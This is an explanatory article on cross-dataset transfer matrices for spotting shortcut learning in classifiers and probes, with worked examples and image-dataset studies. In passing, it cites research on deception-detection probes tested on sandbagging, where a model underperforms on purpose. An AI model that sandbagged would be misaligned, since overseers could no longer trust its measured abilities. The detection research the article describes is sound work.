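# Cross-dataset transfer matrices for detecting shortcuts in classifiers

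## What a transfer matrix is and how it is built

A cross-dataset transfer matrix is a table that shows how well classifiers, one trained on each of several datasets, perform on every dataset in the group. A classifier is a program that learns from examples labelled by people to sort inputs into categories, such as photographs with and without a car. Researchers use the table, usually drawn as a heatmap, to judge whether a classifier has learned the property they wanted it to detect or some incidental feature of its training data.

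The usual way to test a classifier is to split one dataset at random, train on one part and measure performance on the held-out part. A high score shows that the classifier did more than memorise individual examples. But both parts come from the same source, so any regularity found throughout the training part is also present in the held-out part. A classifier that relies on a shortcut specific to that dataset can therefore still score well.

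*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location. All three also solve a held-out test with the same layout, so the score on that test doesn't show which rule a classifier learned. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network on the task, and it learned location. On new pictures that broke the link between location and category, it did no better than random guessing.

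The concept is the property that the designers want the classifier to detect, which here is shape. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training dataset but relies on something other than the concept. It often exploits a dataset artefact, a feature left by how people collected, wrote, formatted or labelled the data. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts a little more narrowly, as rules that succeed on data like the training data and fail on data that differ systematically from it. Their definition is awkward for reading a matrix because the location rule would also succeed on a second collection of stars and moons with the same layout, even though it has nothing to do with shape.

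### The cells, rows and columns

A transfer matrix is built from several datasets labeled for the same concept. The cell M(i, j) is the score of a classifier trained on dataset i and tested on held-out examples from dataset j. Diagonal cells, M(i, i), are self scores, and all others are transfer scores. Filling the n² cells for n datasets requires training n classifiers. In the invented numbers below, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

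| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.97 |

Judged by the diagonal alone, all three classifiers would look excellent. Each row shows one classifier's scores on all the test sets. The row's average without the diagonal cell (0.77 for A) summarises how well training on that dataset transfers to the others. *Benchmarking community drug response prediction models* (Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues, 2025) uses this average to compare five collections of laboratory drug tests as training sources.

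A column holds the test set fixed and varies the training data, so it summarises how well classifiers trained on other datasets perform on that test set. *Multi-style conversion for semantic segmentation of lesions in fundus images* (2024), a study of retinal photographs, treats the column as a rough measure of similarity between datasets. However, scores in a column can also be low because the test set is hard.

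A and B form a block because each transfers well to the other and badly to C. A block suggests that its datasets share a concept or an artefact. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found such blocks in a grid that mixed datasets about breaches of written regulations with datasets about unsafe content. Even the classifier trained on the best single source failed on the other family of datasets.

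Each transfer score M(i, j) can be compared with two diagonal entries. M(i, i) is the same classifier's score on its own dataset, and M(j, j) is the score of a classifier trained on dataset j and tested on the same test set. The comparison with M(j, j) shows whether a classifier can do well on that test set at all. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a deception detector scored 0.606 on cases of sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose, while a detector trained on the sandbagging data scored 0.869, so the transferred detector missed information that was present in the data.

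*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) made the method well known with a table that has training datasets in rows and test datasets in columns. Some papers swap the axes, which turns every statement about a row into one about a column, so it helps to check the caption first. Others omit part of the table. *Empirical Evaluation of Public HateSpeech Datasets* (2024), for example, prints an asterisk in place of each self score, so readers can't compare the transfer scores with the self scores.

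### Linear probes

Many recent matrices concern linear probes, which are small classifiers that take a large language model's activations as input. A large language model, the type of program behind chatbots, processes text in successive layers, and its activations are the long lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and treats a high total as a "yes". Training finds weights that give high totals to labelled examples of one class and low totals to those of the other. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. Some researchers skip training and use the direction from the average of one class to the average of the other.

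Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers because they take a reading at each layer without changing the model. So in a matrix of probes, the language model usually stays the same and only the probe's weights change from row to row. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, cautions that a successful probe shows that the activations carry information about a property, but not that the model uses that information.

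Success also does not show what the probe relies on. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that a probe trained to detect malicious requests from the activations of a small Google model was right 99.6% of the time on data like its training data. It was right 29.5% of the time on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests.

### Building the table

Building a transfer matrix begins with aligning the labels, because a cell means little if two datasets use the same word for different things. Different words can also mean the same thing, and Torralba and Efros point out that one labeller's "grass" may be another's "lawn". Existing datasets may share few usable categories. *A Testbed for Cross-Dataset Analysis* (2015) set out to align twelve image collections. In one version of the result, reported in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, 105 categories from ImageNet, a large photograph collection,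 match 95 in Caltech256, but only 7 in ETH80 and 4 in a-Yahoo. Labels can still disagree after the category names are matched, so somebody has to check a sample from each dataset against one written definition.

Every dataset needs its own test portion, set aside before any training, and every classifier in a column should be tested on the same portion. *Salient Objects in Clutter* (2021) draws 800 training and 200 test images at random from each dataset. Methods with more to tune need more portions. Sadhu and colleagues split each of their domains into four parts: one to fit the probe, one to choose the layer, one to set the decision threshold and one to test on, with no text shared between parts.

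The next step is to search every pair of datasets for exact and near duplicates. Datasets that draw on the same websites, or on each other, can share examples. If the training data of i contains a copy of a test example from j, M(i, j) partly measures memorization. Looser kinds of overlap are also worth measuring. Sadhu and colleagues found that 68% of their test cases shared a source rule with the training data, but removing the overlap left the score almost unchanged (0.962 against 0.956).

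Training size and the ratio of positives to negatives should be equal across rows. Torralba and Efros gave each of their image classifiers 500 positive and 2,000 negative examples, the most that their smaller datasets allowed. Partin and colleagues kept the full datasets, which range from 4,941 to 286,665 measurements. The largest was the best training source, which they attributed to its size and its greater variety of drugs and cell lines. Their matrix doesn't show how much of this advantage would remain if the training sets were the same size. However, equalising discards data and may understate what a large dataset can do, so running both versions seems better where resources allow.

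Model settings are easier to get wrong. The experimenter has to choose how long to train, how strongly to regularize the weights and, for a probe, which layer to read. These choices should rest on the training dataset alone. Partin and colleagues stop training when the error on a validation portion of the training dataset no longer improves, and they use the target only for the final score. Even honest selection can raise a score considerably. When Sadhu and colleagues took untrained random directions and used their procedure to pick the best of 17 layers, the average score was 0.71 instead of 0.5. If the experimenter picks the layer by its score on the target, the score in the transfer cell includes this kind of gain.

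Effort should also be equal across rows. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), increasing the probe budget roughly 25-fold raised transfer scores for lie detection by 0.030 on average and self scores by 0.023. These gains are small, but they could change the order of rows with similar scores.

A single training run per row is rarely enough for a neural network. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times on one dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in their random elements. On ordinary test data they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentence pairs that swap subject and object (whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor"), they scored between 0.0% and 66.2%. Scores that vary little on the diagonal can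 therefore vary widely elsewhere in the row. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) recommends also repeating the earlier stage, which produces the language model itself, when the test data differ from the training data.

Linear probes are steadier because, as Alain and Bengio note, the fitting problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The choice of training examples still matters. Sadhu and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.014 within a domain over 50 random draws of ten labelled pairs.

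Each cell should also have a confidence interval. A common way to compute one is the bootstrap, which *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies to its test prompts. The method draws many new test sets from the original with replacement, scores the classifier on each, and takes the range of the middle 95% of scores as the interval. This interval reflects variation from the choice of test examples but not from training, so the spread across training runs should be reported as well.

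### Which score to put in a cell

Most classifiers output a number for each example, and a threshold turns that number into a decision. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions. Suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two negatives score 0.7 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.5, accuracy is three out of five, because one positive scores below the threshold and one negative scores above it.

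AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, and it needs no threshold. In the example, the positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 whatever the mix of classes, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value clearly below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed, with negatives tending to score above positives. If both classes have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, and their means are d standard deviations apart, then AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A gap of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.92 and three give 0.98, so a fall from 0.98 to 0.92 represents the same loss of separation as a fall from 0.92 to 0.76.

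Average precision emphasizes the top of the ranking. It is calculated by going down the list from the highest score, recording at each positive the share of examples so far that are positive, and averaging those shares. The example gives 1, 1 and 3/4, which average 0.92. The chance level is the share of positives in the test set. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains this for the closely related area under the precision-recall curve. Torralba and Efros tested image classification on 50 positives and 1,000 negatives, so chance there is about 0.048, and even a score of 0.30 is about six times the chance level.

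Average precision is comparable across columns only if the test sets contain the same share of positives. For this reason, *CoCoScore*, a text-mining study, recomputes its precision-recall areas as if every dataset held 10% positives. Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer precision-recall curves when positives are rare, since the curves show how many of the flagged cases are truly positive. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that precision-recall curves are better in such cases. For a transfer matrix, AUROC's fixed chance level is the more useful property.

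Accuracy has a different weakness, which is that it can fall even when the ranking doesn't change. Halving all five scores in the example leaves AUROC at 0.83 but puts every score below 0.5, so accuracy drops from 60% to 40%. Scores often shift like this on new datasets. Sadhu and colleagues tested probes on all 380 ordered pairs of their 20 regulatory domains and found that AUROC averaged 0.943, compared with 0.952 within the training domain. Accuracy at a threshold carried over from the training domain averaged 0.880 but fell to 0.556 in the worst cases. In a matrix of accuracies, some of those probes would have appeared to have learned nothing that transfers.

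The two faults can also occur together. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), the AUROC of probes for harmful requests fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.701 and 0.860 on a set that pairs harmful requests with closely matched harmless ones. At their old thresholds, the probes also flagged at least 48 of the 70 harmless requests, and choosing a new threshold on matched pairs still left an error of 0.23 to 0.33. The 29.5% on HarmBench is the share of correct decisions, so we can't tell from it which fault was responsible.

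Some papers convert the cells into percentage drops from the self score. *A Deeper Look at Facial Expression Dataset Bias* (2019) argues that these drops are informative, while raw values mean little when datasets differ in size and difficulty. But a classifier with a low self score may show a small drop simply because it has little performance to lose. Partin and colleagues saw this with tCNNS, which looked good on the relative measure only because it was the weakest of their six models within datasets. Percentage drops can also understate losses in AUROC, because a fall from 1.0 to 0.5 counts as a 50% drop even though the classifier then ranks no better than chance.

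## Theory: what a pattern in the matrix implies and what it leaves open

The scores in a matrix are easier to interpret alongside an example where we know exactly what rule each classifier follows. The example below uses invented numbers and is simple enough that one formula gives the score in every cell.

### Two features and four datasets

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two features. The concept feature, x_c, equals 0.5y plus noise, and the style feature, x_s, equals 1.5ay plus noise. The two noise terms are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The number a is constant within a dataset and determines how style correlates with the label. In datasets A and B, a = +1, so positives tend to have high style values. In C, a = 0, so style is independent of the label. In D, a = −1, so positives tend to have low style values.

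Suppose the positives are false statements and the style feature tracks statement length. False statements are then longer than true ones in A and B, equally long in C and shorter in D. The labels mean the same thing and the concept feature is equally informative in all four datasets.

Given unlimited training data from dataset i, the log-odds that an example is positive are x_c + 3a_i·x_s. The best possible classifier is therefore linear and weights the two features in the proportion (0.5, 1.5a_i). On dataset j, the positives get an average score of 0.25 + 2.25·a_i·a_j and the negatives get minus that amount. Within each class the scores have a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 2.25·a_i²). Dividing the gap between the averages by the standard deviation gives d, and putting d into the earlier formula, AUROC = Φ(d/√2), gives

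AUROC(i, j) = Φ( √2·(0.25 + 2.25·a_i·a_j) / √(0.25 + 2.25·a_i²) )

From A to C, for instance, the style term in the numerator is zero because a_j = 0. That leaves √2 × 0.25 / √2.5 ≈ 0.22, and Φ(0.22) is about 0.59. The other entries in the matrix are calculated the same way.

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C | Tested on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (a = +1) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
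| B (a = +1) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| C (a = 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| D (a = −1) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

### Reading the example

Transfer between A and B looks perfect, with scores of 0.99 in all four cells of the 2×2 table. A classifier that saw only the length of the statements would score 0.98 in the same cells, so almost none of that performance depends on the concept. A researcher who had only these two datasets could easily conclude that the classifier detects falsehood. Adding ten more datasets with the same length cue would not reveal the error.

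C is the one dataset without a usable shortcut, and it has the lowest self score and the most even row. Choosing the training set with the highest self score would therefore discard the only classifier that relies on the concept alone. In comparisons of models, better performance on the training distribution often goes with better performance elsewhere, but Teney, Lin and colleagues report in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the relation is sometimes reversed. An even row only hints that a classifier relies on the concept, since a classifier that guesses at random also has one.

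The diagonal scores are misleading in a second way. C's classifier scores 0.76 on A, while A's own classifier scores 0.99, because C's classifier misses the length cue, which nobody wanted it to use. Normally such a gap would suggest that the transferred classifier had missed something useful in the data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes a real example. Its reference model for each test environment had learned that environment's own correlations and performed exceptionally well, but it depended completely on an artificial cue.

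Transfer is also asymmetric, at 0.59 from A to C and 0.76 from C to A, so no single "distance" between A and C can reproduce both cells. The scores differ because A's classifier puts three times as much weight on style as on the concept, while C's puts no weight on style.

The 0.04 from A to D is a reversed ranking. With the threshold at zero, A's classifier labels only about 10% of D correctly. A classifier that had learned nothing would not score this far below chance. Networks trained on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted so that colour correlates with the label, show the same effect. In two of its environments colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time, and in the third it disagrees 90% of the time. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so no rule based on shape can exceed 75% accuracy. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022)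 reports that ordinary training and the published alternatives it compares reach at most 10.5% in the reversed environment, about what a rule based on colour alone would get. Reversed rankings also occur in probes for deception, where nobody planted the cue.

Swapped labels can also cause a reversed ranking, and the rest of the column can help rule this out. If D were a copy of A with its labels swapped, C's classifier would score 0.24 on D. It scores 0.76 in the matrix above, so a rule that works elsewhere also works on D, and the reversal must come from something specific to A's and B's classifiers.

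### Why a classifier takes the cue at all

In the example, neither feature alone determines the label, so any classifier that maximises accuracy on A has to use both. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, point out that many theoretical accounts of shortcuts make the same assumption. They ask why classifiers still use shortcuts when the concept alone determines the label.

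Nagarajan and colleagues divide handwritten digits into two classes, the first five digits and the last five, and represent them so that a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly. They then add a feature that stands in for background colour and vary how often it matches the class in training. At test time it never matches. The classifier does worse on the test data as the training correlation gets stronger, even though it could separate the training classes perfectly without the added feature. The researchers trace this to two kinds of skew that the correlation creates in the data, one geometric and one statistical. They prove that, in their simplified tasks, linear classifiers don't use the added feature when both skews are absent.

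A classifier trained on dataset A can rely on a cue even when A contains everything it needs to learn the concept. A low transfer score from A to C therefore does not by itself show that A lacks the necessary examples.

### Pooling two datasets that fail on each other

A and D transfer to each other about as badly as two datasets can, but a single classifier trained on an equal mixture of both scores 0.76 on all four datasets. In the mixture, half of the positives have an average style value of +1.5 and half have −1.5, and the same is true of the negatives. The average style value is therefore the same in both classes, so the classifier gives style zero weight. Its weights are proportional to (0.5, 0), which makes it the same classifier as C's.

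Poor transfer between two datasets does not prove that no general rule exists. A rule can work in both datasets even if training on either one alone gives the classifier no reason to prefer it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about probes for truth in language models. Earlier researchers had taken failed transfer as evidence that a model has no general representation of truth, but Ying and colleagues argue that the probes may have failed to find it. Their own probes' performance on the difficult datasets recovers when they train on all the datasets together. They add that good transfer doesn't rule out narrower directions, since a probe can combine a general direction with one that works only in its own domain.

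The cancellation depends on the mixture. If A, B and D are pooled in equal parts, the cue points one way in two thirds of the data. A least-squares linear fit then gives style a third of the weight it gives the concept, and scores 0.91 on A and B, 0.75 on C and 0.50 on D, so adding a dataset has made the classifier useless on D. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) finds a comparable dependence in Colored MNIST. The gap between typical and worst-environment performance stays large when colour agrees with the label 70% of the time in the added environment, but becomes much smaller when colour disagrees 80% of the time.

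Pooling can also mislead. If some third feature reveals which dataset an example came from, a flexible classifier can learn "long means false in A, short means false in D". It will score close to 0.99 on both, but what it learned about length will not help on a dataset it has never seen. Recovery under joint training therefore shows that one classifier can accurately classify the pooled datasets, not that it learned the concept.

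### How different a test set has to be

C and D expose the shortcut because they remove or reverse the length cue. Real test sets often only weaken it, which may reveal little. By the formula, A's classifier still scores 0.89 on a dataset with a = 0.5, where the cue is half as strong as in A. It outscores C's classifier until a falls to about 0.24, so a researcher who compared the two on a dataset with a above that value would prefer the one that depends on length.

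Research on domain generalisation, which studies how to train classifiers for unfamiliar datasets, has run into this difficulty. On its standard benchmarks, ordinary training often beats methods designed to avoid shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the benchmarks are at fault. Most show "accuracy on the line", meaning that models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also have higher accuracy on the shifted test data. If relying on the cue lowered accuracy on the shifted data, this strong positive relation should disappear. A related paper by Salaudeen, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one condition for an informative test, which is that the non-causal correlations reverse or become sufficiently weak. Several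 good off-diagonal scores in a transfer matrix are therefore weak evidence against a shortcut unless there is some reason to think that the suspected cue changed between the datasets.

A test set can also contain the change without the average score showing it. Suppose 80% of a test set resembles A and 20% resembles D. A's classifier scores 0.82 on the whole set, above the 0.76 of the classifier that uses only the concept, even though it ranks the examples in the D-like part almost completely backwards. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for subsets of this kind. They found coherent groups of examples, sometimes more than half of the test set, on which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution did worse. A matrix with one cell per pair of datasets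 cannot show this, so it is worth breaking a good transfer score down by topic, length or source before trusting it.

### A bound on the error after transfer

The example depends on particular numbers. A more general statement comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, who limit how much error a classifier can make on a new dataset. Call the training dataset the source, S, and the test dataset the target, T. For any classifier h from a given family, such as all linear classifiers,

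ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are h's error rates on the source and the target. The bound concerns decisions at a threshold, so it applies to accuracy and not directly to AUROC.

The middle term, ½·d(S, T), is half the divergence between the source and target inputs, and needs no labels. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the two disagree with each other on the source and how often they do so on the target. It ignores differences in the inputs that cannot change the decision of any classifier in the family. The last term, λ, is the sum of the errors that the best joint classifier makes on the two datasets, where "best" means that no other member of the family has a smaller sum.

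To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint classifier. Whenever h is wrong on a target example, either h* is wrong too or h and h* disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most ½·d(S, T). On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds a term that shrinks as the sample grows.

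Label disagreement enters the bound through λ. Suppose two datasets have the same distribution of inputs, but their two groups of labellers would disagree on 20% of them. The divergence is zero, but any classifier must be wrong on each disputed input according to one of the groups, so λ is at least 0.20. Ben-David and colleagues also prove a version of the bound with a separate term for the difference between the two labelling rules.

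λ is hard to estimate in the setting that they had in mind, where the target has few labels or none. They remark that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate it would have no need to transfer a classifier in the first place. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) accordingly calls this term "nonestimable" and finds some version of it across the bounds it reviews. The builder of a transfer matrix is better placed, because every dataset in it has labels. Training on two datasets together and adding up the errors on each gives an estimate of λ that is, if anything, too high.

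### Why the bound cannot name a cause

In the example, transfer from A to B has a source error of 0.057, a divergence of zero and a λ of 0.114, so the bound puts the target error at 0.17 or less. The bound is this low even though the classifier relies almost entirely on length. It has no term for which features a classifier uses, so a low value is no evidence that the classifier uses the right ones.

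From A to D, the source error is again 0.057, but λ is 0.62 because even the best joint classifier is wrong on 31% of each dataset. Half the divergence is at least 0.33, since a rule based on the concept feature and one based on style disagree on 33% of A and 67% of D. The three terms add up to more than 1, so the bound allows any error on D. The labels in A and D follow the same definition, so a high λ doesn't establish label disagreement either. It can also mean that the concept is hard to detect from the available features and that the easier cue conflicts between the datasets.

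The individual terms are no better as explanations. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give an example in which each input is a single number. The source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. The target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. The divergence is as large as it can be for a family of classifiers that includes all intervals, because the two sets of inputs do not overlap. Yet the rule "positive between −½ and 1½" makes no errors on either set.

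Zhao and colleagues then shift both sets of inputs onto the range from 0 to 1. The inputs now match perfectly, so the divergence is zero, but every value has opposite labels in the source and target. A classifier with a perfect source score therefore has a target error of 100%. The shift left the labels unchanged but discarded the information that distinguished source inputs from target inputs. Something similar could happen to a probe, since a layer of a language model also transforms the input and may discard distinctions in the text.

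So the divergence can be at its maximum when transfer is perfect and at zero when transfer fails completely. The bound only limits how large the transfer error can be, and a high error is compatible with several combinations of the bound's terms. The divergence is still somewhat useful for comparing sources. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to separate positive from negative Amazon reviews, and estimated the distance between product categories by training another classifier to tell the categories apart. With clothing reviews as the target, more distant source categories gave higher errors. They assumed λ was negligible, which is reasonable because words of praise and complaint keep their meaning across products, and they warned that their curves were not numerical estimates of the true error.

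### Changed inputs and changed labels

A more direct approach is to split an observed loss in performance. Two datasets can differ in which inputs they contain, which statisticians call covariate shift, or in how likely each label is for the same input. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate the two by using a set of shared inputs, common in both datasets, as a stepping stone. Let R_i(x) be the classifier's average loss on input x when the labels behave as in dataset i, and let E_i, E_j and E_shared be averages over the inputs of i, of j and of the shared set. Then

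loss on j − loss on i = (E_shared[R_i] − E_i[R_i]) + E_shared[R_j − R_i] + (E_j[R_j] − E_shared[R_j])

The first term is large if the shared inputs are harder than the typical input in i. The middle term measures the effect of changing how the labels depend on the inputs while keeping the inputs fixed. The last term is large if the classifier does badly on inputs that are common in j but rare or absent in i. In the paper's main example, a model that predicts employment from census data is right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. A large middle term would mean that people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of a job in the two states, and the remedy would be new labels or additional features. If the last term were large, the remedy would be data on groups that are rare in West Virginia.

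*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a simpler two-part version and adds a search for subgroups with large losses, because these can occur even when the average change is small.

The middle term can reflect a reversed shortcut as well as label disagreement, so the three terms do not separate disagreement from differences in content. In the two-feature example, a statement with a concept value of 0 and a style value of 1 is positive with probability 0.95 in A and 0.05 in D, although every labeller applied the same definition. A real disagreement between labellers can produce the same kind of change in the relation between inputs and labels. Only a person who relabels a sample from each dataset can tell the two causes apart.

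*Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* proves that models can learn shortcuts even under covariate shift, where the bias affects only which inputs are in the training data. A classifier with no shortcut can also lose performance on a new dataset. *GRIT* (2025) divides the risk on a target into the risk on the source, a part due to changes in the stable features and a part due to changes in the unstable ones. Using only stable features eliminates the last part, but performance can still fall if, for example, the target contains more borderline cases.

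A fifth dataset, E, is a simple example of a hard test set. It has no length cue, and its concept feature is half as strong, at 0.25y plus noise. C's classifier scores 0.64 on E, not much above the 0.59 that A's classifier scored on C, but for a different reason. The difference shows in the self scores, since E's is also 0.64 while C's is 0.76.

Cai and colleagues allow the user to replace the full input with any summary of it. If the summary reliably measured the concept, a loss that remained with the concept held fixed would suggest that the classifier uses something besides the concept. Most concepts, however, have no such independent measurement. The method also requires the datasets to overlap. If one contains short factual claims and the other long conversations, they share almost no inputs, and no split of the scores can show whether the same input would have received the same label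 in both.

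## Matrices over images, medical scans and abusive language

The four invented datasets differed only in how statement length related to the label. Real datasets differ in many ways at once, because different people collected them for different purposes. A low transfer score can reflect any of those differences. Researchers have built transfer matrices for photographs, chest X-rays and abusive posts, and the most informative of these studies also included an experiment that changed one thing at a time.

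### Cars and people in six photograph collections

Before Torralba and Efros began their study, hardly anyone had published results for a classifier trained on one image dataset and tested on another. They chose six datasets that were in active use and shared some labelled objects: SUN09, LabelMe, PASCAL VOC 2007, ImageNet, Caltech-101 and MSRC. SUN09 and LabelMe mostly show whole scenes, in which a car may be partly hidden. Caltech-101 and MSRC show single objects, and Caltech-101's cars mostly appear from the side.

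They trained classifiers to decide whether a photograph contained a car, and others to decide whether it contained a person, using equal numbers of examples from each collection. They also trained detectors, which find the object's position in the picture. The table gives part of the matrix for car classification. The scores are average precision in percent, and chance is about 5.

| Trained on | SUN09 | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | Mean on the other five | Percent drop |
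|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 19.8 | 30% |
| PASCAL | 10.1 | 35.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 7% |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 36.0 | 57.4 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 40% |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 33.1 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 73% |

Across all six collections, the mean self score is 53.4 and the mean transfer score is 27.5. Torralba and Efros note that a loss of this size would turn the winner of the PASCAL competition into one of its worst entries. The Caltech-101 classifier lost the most, falling from 96.9 on its own test set to an average of 26.7 on the others, and it did little better than chance on SUN09.

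The classifier trained on PASCAL has an average loss of only 7% because it did better on ImageNet and Caltech-101 than on PASCAL itself. PASCAL's photographs are harder, and even this classifier scored only 35.2 on them.

Most of the collections came from the Internet, so Torralba and Efros found the losses surprising. They suspected four causes. Selection bias occurs when a collection favours certain kinds of picture, such as street scenes or the results of a keyword search. Capture bias comes from photographers' habits. In a Google image search for "mug", for example, almost every handle pointed to the right. Label bias arises when labellers apply different names or boundaries to the same things. Negative-set bias arises when the pictures without the object, which are meant to represent the rest of the world, cover only a small part of it.

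The matrix combines the effects of all four kinds of bias. A classifier that learned "side view of a car" would fail on other collections because of capture bias. If labellers had agreed that only racing cars count as cars, the classifier would fail because of label bias, and a better algorithm could not fix that.

### Changing only the negatives

Torralba and Efros separately tested one of the four causes, unrepresentative negatives. A boat classifier, for instance, may succeed by detecting water if few of its negatives show rivers or lakes without boats. To measure this dependence, they trained a detector on each collection's own positives and negatives and tested it twice on positives from that collection, once with negatives from the same collection and once with negatives from all six. Both tests used the same number of negatives, so the chance level was the same.

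For cars, average precision fell from 67.6 to 53.8 on SUN09, from 62.4 to 51.3 on LabelMe and from 56.3 to 47.1 on PASCAL. Part of the performance on these collections therefore depended on which other objects and backgrounds they contained. ImageNet's score rose from 60.5 to 65.2, which Torralba and Efros attribute to the great variety of its negatives. Caltech-101 stayed at 97.7, probably because its cars are so easy to find that the negatives hardly matter.

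Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues made the reverse change in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*. They tested cow classifiers on cows from another collection but took the negatives from the training collection. With the better of their image features, a classifier trained on a collection called MSRCORID scored 14.1 when both cows and negatives came from PASCAL, and 69.4 when the negatives came from MSRCORID instead. The difference shows how much a single cell can depend on the choice of negatives. It doesn't prove that the classifier recognised PASCAL's cows, since familiar negatives may get reliably low scores and make any unfamiliar picture look positive by comparison. For a classifier trained on ETH80, whose pictures come from a laboratory, the same change raised the score on PASCAL's cows only from 7.2 to 11.2.

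### How much a borrowed photograph is worth

A transfer score also depends on the amount of training data, so Torralba and Efros asked how many examples from one collection would replace one example from another. Let AP(i, j, n) be the average precision on dataset j after training on n examples from dataset i. The sample value α is the number that satisfies

AP(j, j, n) = AP(i, j, n/α)

The reported α for LabelMe cars on the PASCAL test set is 0.26, so it takes 1/0.26, or nearly four, LabelMe cars to match one PASCAL car. Improving a PASCAL classifier trained on 1,250 cars by about 10 points would take roughly ten times as many PASCAL cars, or about 50,000 LabelMe cars.

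A training example from another dataset was always worth less than one from the dataset used for testing. The values were also asymmetric. A PASCAL car was worth 0.88 of an ImageNet car on ImageNet, while an ImageNet car was worth only 0.40 of a PASCAL car on PASCAL. Cars from the other collections in the comparison had no measurable value on Caltech-101. Torralba and Efros describe the value of existing datasets for real-world use as "better than nothing, but not by much".

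A single α describes the relation well only if the two learning curves have the same shape, with one shifted to the right of the other. On logarithmic plots the curves were roughly straight and did not level off, so this assumption was reasonable over the range tested. The assumption fails when a classifier relies on a cue that the test set lacks. In the two-feature example, a classifier trained on A scored only 0.59 on C even with unlimited data, while C's own classifier scored 0.76.

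### Percent drop and its critics

The last column of the table gives Torralba and Efros's summary statistic, the percentage drop from the self score to the mean transfer score. It can be very misleading when the test sets differ in difficulty. The ImageNet classifier for "person" has a drop of −63%, because it averaged 33.9 on the other collections and 20.7 on ImageNet.

The value is negative because two of the test sets are easy. The classifier scored 76.7 on Caltech-101 and 61.0 on MSRC, but only between 8.9 and 11.8 on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL. Without the two easy sets, its mean transfer score would be 10.6 and the drop would be 49%. The sign of the result therefore depends on which datasets are in the table.

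Comparing each cell with the score of the classifier trained on the same collection as the test set avoids this problem. On Caltech-101, for example, the ImageNet classifier scores 76.7 and Caltech-101's own classifier scores 99.6. Across all five collections, the ImageNet classifier scores between 22% and 58% lower than the collection's own classifier.

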